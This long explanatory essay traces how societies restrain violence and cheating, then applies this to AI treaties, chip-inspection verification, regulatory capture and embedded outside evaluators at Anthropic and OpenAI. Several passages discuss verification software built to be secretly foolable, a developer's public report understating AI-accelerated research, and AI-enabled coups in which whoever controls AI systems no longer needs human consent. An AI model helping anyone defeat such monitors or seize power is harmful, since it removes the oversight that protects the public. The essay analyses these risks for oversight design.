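Small groups of people can also restrain their members without a ruler. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherer bands stay roughly equal because weaker members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. He calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", according to a review in American Scientist. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, report that hunter-gatherers punish rule-breakers with anything from ridicule to expulsion and execution. They add that deadly weapons probably helped keep bands equal by making physical strength matter less.

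Farming upset this balance. Some families could store a surplus and use it to gain followers, and people who depended on irrigation could not easily leave a despot.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why a despot might nevertheless keep the peace. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so farmers have little reason to produce more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same farmers every year does better if they prosper. Suppose farmers would produce 100 sacks of grain without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one sack. The ruler's best rate is 50%, which brings in 25 of the remaining 50 sacks. If a feud between two villages would destroy ten sacks, the ruler would lose five, and so would gain by stopping the feud for anything less than that. The tax rate gives the ruler a stake in the group's output, somewhat as relatedness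 does for the members in Frank's model. (A ruler who expects to lose power soon has no such stake and may go back to plunder.)

Olson's argument does not explain why some states grew to hold tens of millions of people. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, attribute this to war. Their simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide, and every square with farming starts as an independent society. A society can gain institutions that help large populations cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy. Maintaining these takes resources, so societies lose them much more easily than they gain them. But larger societies and those with more of these institutions win more wars, and the losers may adopt the winners' institutions. Selection within and between groups therefore favours opposite traits, as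 in Wilson's example of altruists and cheaters.

In the simulation, military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread outward from the Eurasian steppe and make victories more decisive. The researchers compared the results with maps of large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when these states existed, but only 16% if it left out the spread of military technology. The 65% figure comes from favourable settings, but the model still explained about half of the variation under a broad range of other settings. The maps show states but not their institutions, so the match is only indirect evidence that war spread the institutions, since states with cavalry might have built empires simply by winning battles.

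*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes against Seshat, a database of past societies. The best-supported explanation combined military technology with increasingly productive farming.

Powers and colleagues argue that people could negotiate good institutions instead of waiting for war to select them. In medieval Europe, a merchant could pay a judge to find out whether a trading partner had unsettled disputes, and a cheated merchant could pay to register a dispute. The judge could fine the cheat but could not force him to pay. Cheats paid anyway, because nobody would trade with them otherwise. A system like this needs no ruler if its members value their future dealings, expect them to continue and cannot hide what they do.

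The merchants' system dealt with fraud, however, which is easier to suppress than violence because merchants could refuse to trade with a cheat. A village had no such option when an army arrived. Powers and colleagues themselves cite archaeological evidence that the first states formed when independent groups joined together, and that both war and trade drove them to join.

### Whether states reduced killing

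In 1278, royal judges in London reviewed 145 killings from the previous 25 years, two of which had followed quarrels over chess. If the city had about 40,000 inhabitants, its homicide rate was about 15 per 100,000 people a year. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gathered about 390 such estimates from more than 90 publications and combined them with modern statistics. European homicide rates fell by a factor of between 10 and 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Some of the studies he reviews follow a single place:

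| Place | Early homicides per 100,000 people a year | Later homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| England | About 20 in the Middle Ages | About 1 in the twentieth century |
| Kent | 3 to 6 in the sixteenth century | 0.3 to 0.7 in the twentieth century |
| Amsterdam | About 50 in the fifteenth century | About 1 in the nineteenth century |

The sociologist Norbert Elias had offered an explanation before most of these figures existed, arguing that people learned to control themselves as states monopolised force and economic ties made people depend on one another. Eisner finds that killings by elites and fights between men in public places fell the most, which makes sense if states were disarming nobles and policing streets. But he also lists the Protestant Reformation and modern individualism as possible causes, and notes that most of the theories came after the data.

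Critics doubt the early figures. Medieval clerks kept court records for legal purposes, not to count crimes, and hardly any usable English records survive from about 1350 to 1559. For Amsterdam, the historian Pieter Spierenburg often had to decide from a description of the injuries whether a death was a homicide, a suicide or an accident. Population estimates are also uncertain. Some historians think London had 80,000 people or more by 1300, and a population that large in 1278 would halve the city's estimated homicide rate. Better medicine has also lowered the homicide rate by saving people who would once have died of their wounds. These objections make the size and timing of the decline uncertain, but all the errors would have to bias the figures in the same direction to produce a tenfold fall where none occurred.

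The better evidence that states reduce violence comes from places where a state arrived or weakened quickly, because even a real decline in violence does not prove that states caused it. In the highlands of New Guinea, Australian patrols stopped most fighting between clans in the mid-twentieth century, and fighting returned in several areas around 1970 as government control weakened. This fits Hobbes's argument, although guns, population growth and land disputes also played a part in the later fighting.

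The evidence from before states is much weaker. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker averaged figures from 21 archaeological sites and concluded that violence had caused about 15% of deaths. He put the worldwide share in the twentieth century at about 3%, including wars, genocides and man-made famines. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied that Pinker's list favoured sites with unusually many victims. Researchers can also undercount or overcount violent deaths from skeletons, because an arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on bone, while a fall can break a skull. In 2016, José María Gómez and colleagues used a larger dataset and estimated that violence caused only about 2% of deaths among the earliest humans, but far more in some later periods.

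Evidence from recent stateless societies is also hard to interpret, because many of them were already fighting nearby expanding states over land or trade goods when they were observed. The strongest evidence that states reduce violence therefore comes from existing states that became better at keeping order. It remains unclear whether the first states made their subjects safer.

### Whether societies are higher-level units

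Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that human society is going through a transition like the one that produced bodies. He followed the largest society of each period and found that it grew while its members became more specialised:

| Society | Population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribe | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk in Mesopotamia, over 5,000 years ago | About 90,000, with its surroundings | More than 10 |
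| Egypt, about 4,000 years ago | More than a million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest modern states | More than a billion | Thousands |

Carmel also argues that people have been nearly inseparable from their societies since the first cities. A small group of hunter-gatherers could leave and found a new band, but no small group of city dwellers had all the skills to survive alone.

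*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* objects that a society does not become able to reproduce just because its members depend on one another. Organisms leave many varied offspring, and selection among them builds complex adaptations. Societies mostly spread by growing, as a clump of aspens does, and seldom produce daughter societies. This is also true of the simulation by Turchin and colleagues, in which states expand by conquest and the losers copy the winners. Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more tightly as the transition proceeds, but some early cities apparently grew large without strong central control.

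The objection is convincing. It doesn't show that a state must be an organism to suppress killing, but it removes one reason to trust existing institutions. Selection refined fair meiosis over a great many generations, while nation states have existed for only a few centuries and have had few competitors.

### Conquest, common enemies and wars between states

Hobbes describes two ways to create a ruler. People can agree to obey one, or a conqueror can spare their lives in return for obedience. Hobbes gives more attention to agreement, but conquest built most of the large early states, including the Persian Empire, the first state with more than ten million people.

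Groups that united voluntarily usually had an enemy in common. The Swiss cantons joined forces against the Habsburgs and the Dutch provinces against Spain. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations form when politicians face a military threat or see an opportunity to expand. Hobbes had warned that allies may go back to fighting each other once their common enemy is gone. The European Union has outlasted the Soviet threat that helped bring its first members together, but it has no army and lets members leave, as Britain did in 2020.

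A foreign rival could help a government unite its AI developers, perhaps in a single national project. But the project's purpose would then be to beat the rival, which would give the developers a reason to hurry. An agreement among all countries would have no outside competitor to hold it together.

Suppressing violence within states also shifted it to wars between them. Hobbes recognized this when he compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed at one another and their spies in neighboring countries. He thought ordinary people suffered less from this than from having no government, because a ruler who guarded the frontier also protected their work.

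Twentieth-century wars made it harder to believe that states suppress violence. About 40 million people died in Europe during the Second World War. At the medieval English homicide rate of 20 per 100,000 a year, it would have taken more than 360 years for as many people to be murdered in a population of 550 million. Wars on this scale are rare, and if Pinker's figures are right, a person's overall risk of violent death still fell, but the remaining risk came from much larger disasters.

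Larger and more centralised societies don't seem to treat their enemies more gently. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that complexity made indiscriminate killing in war more or less likely. A government could similarly stop its own AI companies from racing one another and then race other governments, with more money and secrecy than any company has.

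### Two arms treaties

Treaties are meant to restrain states, which have no ruler above them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1975. Each has about 190 members.

| | NPT | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No new nuclear-armed states beyond the five it recognises | No biological weapons for anyone |
| Verification | International inspectors account for nuclear material | No inspectors |
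| Sanctions | Loss of nuclear aid and trade, referral to the UN Security Council | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Exit | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |
| A major failure | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have nearly identical exit rules, so those rules cannot explain why the BWC is weaker. The main difference is that outsiders can detect a nuclear weapons program more easily. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes a reactor or a large enrichment plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of missing plutonium as potentially enough for a weapon. A laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a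 Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules for the BWC, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching violators.

Nuclear inspectors can miss violations too. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then asked its member states for wider access, including to places they had not declared.

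In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but half a century later only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because the United States also promised to defend allies such as Japan and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the incentives that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can offer as weak. The agency can help countries build civilian nuclear power and withhold that help from those that seek weapons, but it cannot use force. The Security Council can authorise force, but each of the five recognised nuclear states can veto this.

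The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognized as nuclear powers kept their own weapons. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The NPT restrained newcomers much more than it restrained the two leading competitors. An AI treaty that copied it could keep smaller countries out of frontier development while the United States and China continued to race.

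### What could stop competition from deciding the future

Assadi asks how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Thousands of years later, nearly everyone was a farmer, although no one had decided on this outcome.

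Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent such an outcome. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban even a practice that gave its adopters an advantage. Societies have tended to become larger, but no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last.

Strong coordination among many independent actors could also suppress competition. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated too, notably to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

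The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this advantage until farmers had ships that could reach them. With a similar advantage, a country that developed AI carefully could fall behind a reckless one and still be secure. Better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would help, but nobody knows whether future technology will favour the defender.

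If at least one of the three conditions is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Someone who put these at 80%, 60% and 70% would have to accept a chance of at least 34%. The formula is only as good as the guesses in it, and Assadi adds that the result should be lower if humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. Its use is to show that a person can dismiss the danger only by being very confident in at least one of the conditions.

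Coordination is difficult even for rational states, because they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. Dividing the land 60 to 40 would spare both the fighting. But the stronger country could use its new land to grow stronger and then demand the rest, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now. A country that is behind in AI might likewise refuse a pause if it expects the leader to resume from a better position.

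Jon Hovi and colleagues have suggested that countries deposit large sums when they sign an environmental treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. Assadi thinks the idea could work for other treaties. A deposit would avoid having to collect a fine from a sovereign state, but both sides would have to trust whoever held the money, and no deposit would deter a government that expected AI to give it lasting military dominance.

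Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code and proving they will keep their promises. Assadi doubts this, because a neural network may be no easier to read than a brain.

### Proposals for an AI treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in 2024. It mainly protects human rights. It exempts national security and sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Several proposals would go much further.

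*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This would give countries a stronger incentive to comply than the IAEA can offer, since most cannot make such chips themselves. The import ban would do less to restrain countries that can, and China is building up its own production.

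The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because such research would weaken the limit. But enforcing that restriction would require governments to monitor researchers as well as chips.

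Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead of a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage a state close to a decisive lead in AI, beginning with cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. Fear of this could keep every state from seeking that lead, so states would police one another without a ruler. But a state would have to know how close its rival was, and a government that overestimated a rival's progress could start a war by mistake.

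A treaty can hold without threats of force if the signatories expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. Suppose a treaty is worth $10 billion a year to a country. Cheating is worth $30 billion a year until someone discovers it, after which the treaty collapses and the country gets nothing. If the treaty would otherwise last 12 years, cheating is profitable only if it stays secret for more than four. Inspectors who find violations within a year or two would be enough to deter cheating. This reasoning fails if a country can win a permanent lead before anyone notices, because losing the treaty would no longer matter to it. Medieval merchants could rely on the threat of lost trade to deter fraud because no single fraud ended trading.

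### How inspectors could verify AI training

Large training runs are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories. They need thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use so much electricity that satellites and power companies can help locate them. But inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

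In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. Each chip would occasionally store a small fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would then examine randomly chosen chips and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the record accounted for the fingerprints.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips to catch a large training run. Suppose a registry lists two million chips. The table shows how many of them inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one used in a forbidden run. The first row is for a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the other rows are for the same model two years later.

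| Efficiency gain | Chips in the forbidden run | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 32,000 | 143 |
| 3-fold a year | 3,600 | About 1,280 |
| 10-fold a year | 320 | About 14,300 |
| 60-fold a year | 9 | About 450,000 |

Random inspection would work very well at first but could become hopeless within two years. It would also miss every chip not on the registry. Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so a registry could record new ones as they leave the factory. But it would have to rely on governments to declare the chips they already own or make at home.

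States would also have to trust the inspection equipment. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on a nuclear disarmament scenario, in which a detector had to report only "yes" or "no" on whether an object was a warhead. Contestants tried to write detector software that looked trustworthy to expert reviewers but could be fooled. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons that it kept. Software for checking AI chips would face the same danger, from opponents with far more resources than the contestants.

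A country that hands over an AI model can keep a copy, which it can't do with plutonium. In this respect, AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear material and closer to biological agents, whose stocks can be regrown from a single vial.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Like the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum share, these alerts could be useful even without enforcement. But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so an inspector would have no clear standard for finding a signatory in breach. On verification it is closer to the BWC than to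 the NPT, and unlike both treaties it is not legally binding.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A coalition can start small, and the companies that signed include two of the leading developers. But these companies compete with others that did not sign, which will tempt them to interpret "where appropriate" loosely.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal. According to Al Jazeera, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. This would be an attempt at the strong multilateral coordination Assadi describes. Independent oversight could supply the verification that the Paris Call lacks, if the overseers could enter data centres and examine chips. Sanctions would be harder to arrange, because the United States and China, which have the most advanced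 AI industries, can each veto Security Council action.

In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature seven years later. The breakthrough came in 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Although they were enemies, neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. To meet Guterres's deadline, the United States and China would have to find a similar common interest within a year, and their agreement would have to restrain their own programmes as well as other countries'.

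## Who polices the regulator

An agency that can stop a training run, or an inspector who can enter any data centre, could use that power for private ends. Enforcers in nature always do something like this, because they have no duty to the group and act in ways that help spread their own genes.

### Enforcers that cheat

A honeybee worker that eats other workers' eggs may still lay her own. If her queen has mated with ten males, the worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.15 to other workers' sons. She therefore benefits genetically when the queen's sons replace other workers' sons, and benefits more when her own sons replace the queen's. Policing others gives her no reason to stop laying, but she is deterred because other workers will probably eat her eggs too.

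A cheat may have a special motive to police others. In Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, the biologist Omar Eldakar points out that a selfish individual does best when the rest of its group is altruistic, so it gains by keeping the others honest. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, give the tree wasp as a likely example, since queens and cheating workers seem to do most of the policing. But they also describe *Diacamma* ants, in which workers with inactive ovaries attack nestmates with developed ones, so not all enforcers are cheats.

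Small differences in resources can determine which members do the policing. In a 1996 model, Frank gave some members slightly more resources than others. All of them competed equally hard, but the better-resourced members spent their whole surplus on policing. When a unit of policing used a tenth of an average member's resources, members with 7.5% more resources than average did twice the average amount of policing, and members with 7.5% less did none. Policing gave the better-resourced members no advantage, since all members ended up with the same fitness.

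The largest AI developers might likewise supply most of the money and experts for an industry body. But they could also influence the rules the body enforces, which the strong members in Frank's model cannot do.

### When corrupt enforcement lasts

Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled enforcers who break their own rules in *Power and Corruption* (2011). Members of a population meet in pairs. Each either cooperates or cheats, and either punishes cheats or leaves them alone. The table shows what each type receives, with the numbers that Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin later used in simulations. The penalty is *p* for an ordinary cheat and *q* for an enforcer who also cheats, and *c* is what an enforcer loses by punishing someone.

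| Payoff to | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a cheat | Meeting an honest enforcer | Meeting a corrupt enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cheat | 4 | 0 | 4 − *p* | −*p* |
| Honest enforcer | 2 | −1 − *c* | 2 | −1 − *c* |
| Corrupt enforcer | 4 | −*c* | 4 − *q* | −*q* − *c* |

Imagine a population of cooperators and corrupt enforcers. A newly arrived cheat would get 4 from each cooperator, the same as a corrupt enforcer does. But when it met a corrupt enforcer it would lose *p*, while another corrupt enforcer would lose *q* + *c*. Corruption therefore persists if

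*p* > *q* + *c*

Corrupt enforcers can persist only if their penalty for cheating is lower than that of ordinary cheats by more than they lose by punishing others. Honest enforcers gain no more than cooperators and also lose something by punishing, so they cannot replace the corrupt ones.

The size of the privilege determines how much cooperation survives. If *p* is 10 and *c* is 0.2, the population settles as follows:

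| Penalty for a corrupt enforcer (*q*) | Share that cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | −1.0 |
| 1.8 | 33% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 8.8 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Above 9.8 | 0% | 0 |

Everyone would get a payoff of 2 if all cooperated and 0 if all cheated without policing. Enforcers who are nearly above the law thus leave the population worse off than if everyone cheated unpoliced, while enforcers with a small privilege keep most of the population cooperating. If enforcers lose that privilege, ordinary cheats displace them and cooperation collapses. ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* therefore reports that a little corruption helps and a lot does harm.

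A year later, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin challenged that conclusion. They pointed out that corruption in real societies goes with lower trust and less investment, and that there is little evidence that it helps people cooperate. They also added a tiny payment from cooperators to enforcers, 0.01 in the simulations, which could represent higher status or a wage from taxes. Honest enforcement then becomes stable if the penalties *p* and *q* are both above 2, the extra profit from cheating a cooperator. Up to 80% of the simulations that began with nearly everyone corrupt ended with honest enforcers in charge, most often when both penalties were harsh and about equal. This favours paying an AI regulator's staff from public money and punishing their offences as severely as a company's.

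Greater power to punish may also attract larger bribes. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment in which players contributed to a common fund under a leader who could punish them. When players could also offer the leader bribes, contributions fell by 25%. Leaders with more power to punish were about twice as likely to accept bribes.

### Hurwicz's circle of guards

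If a regulator needs a supervisor, the supervisor may need one too, and so on without end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem, which goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He suggests closing the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched keeps each guard honest.

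Guards who police one another could still collude. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. The arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame, so they did not need to be unusually virtuous to act. A group of guards therefore needs at least one member who gains more by exposing the others than by joining them.

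Hurwicz also puts some faith in officials he calls "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption, and in voters, who can remove a bad supervisor. A successor who has seen this happen has a selfish reason to behave. But voters can act only if they find out what the regulator is doing, which is difficult when the evidence is technical and companies keep much of it secret.

### How companies capture a regulator

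Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. It seldom requires bribes. An agency that depends on developers to explain their models may gradually adopt the developers' view of which risks matter.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. These figures count experts' opinions and don't measure how often the influence worked.

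The research group OpenSecrets found that 158 organisations lobbied the US federal government about AI in 2022 and more than 450 did in 2023. OpenAI's own spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But charities and unions lobby too, and spending does not show whose lobbying succeeded. A document published by *Time* magazine in 2023 is stronger evidence of influence. In it, OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and the draft that the European Parliament later approved did not, though other companies had asked for the same thing.

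Regulators may also be lenient toward a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Government officials take jobs with AI companies too. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, after leaving office. Such a move does not prove that anyone did a favour. If an AI regulator could not hire from industry, it would lose access to many of the people who understand frontier models.

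Rules can favour established companies even if the regulator is honest. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies removes most of this burden, but only until they grow large enough to challenge the leaders.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for government control over frontier training "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He has a point. Amodei heads a leading developer, Anthropic, which already has the safety staff, lawyers and evaluators that his rules would require. A newcomer would have to hire them and then wait for an official's permission to compete.

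However, the plan applies to frontier developers, not to the many start-ups that build on their models. Its speed limit would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals if AI is already accelerating Anthropic's research. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, which would cost most companies the least. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Sacks himself had kept hundreds of investments in companies linked to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest.

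A rule may benefit both the public and the company that proposed it, so the company's motives don't show whether the regulator is independent. More useful questions are whether the agency could block one of Anthropic's own training runs, and whether it would approve a newcomer as quickly as Anthropic if both passed the same tests. The answers depend on who appoints the agency's officials and how the law defines the tests.

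### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now has employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that it cannot veto the team's reports.

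Those terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have stopped them from publishing, though it made no redactions.

The new arrangement soon produced a disagreement. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section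 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 5 November METR also published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, then argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the company had already said that it might meet the threshold soon.

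Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is legitimate, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything about its research. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

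A month before METR's team moved in, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR's record is some evidence against capture, since its May review (METR, 2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But METR has criticised Anthropic while rating the risk as low, and has not yet had to tell the company that a profitable model is too dangerous to keep using.

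Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks, a practice with a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that colleagues stationed at banks had become deferential to those banks, and one said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Those supervisors had legal authority, which METR lacks.

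OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less freedom. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the company's November agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce give each a limited task. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

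OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it could also keep bad news from the public until after a product launch.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms that Apollo negotiated. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence of its own staff, who are often the best witnesses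 to a problem.

Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that hopes for such an offer has a motive to stay on good terms with the company.

### When the state keeps the power for itself

A regulator that companies cannot influence may be even more dangerous if a government uses it against opponents. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Richard Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The company kept the licences, but its share price fell sharply. A president who controlled licences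 for frontier AI could threaten a developer in the same way, perhaps to make its models favour the government.

A government has already tried to use its power over an AI company to loosen restrictions on how its models are used. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. That is a reasonable concern in a democracy, but the label went far beyond cancelling a contract. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

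Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems could do that work, a small group that controlled the systems would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials. Taxpayers might lose influence too. Olson's settled bandit protects farmers because he lives on their harvest, and a ruler whose income came mostly from AI would have less reason to protect his subjects. The risk is greatest if one agency or national project controls all the most capable models, but that arrangement would also suppress racing most completely.

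### Ways to keep enforcers honest

Several enforcers are harder to capture than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of three evaluators has a one-in-three chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it about 4% of the time. If they share funders, friends and a data source, the figure could be close to 33%. The evaluators also have to examine the same thing. OpenAI's assessors mostly have different tasks, so when one misses a problem, the others may not be looking for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have been another check. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, notes that the trust had the authority to request an outside review and had not done so.

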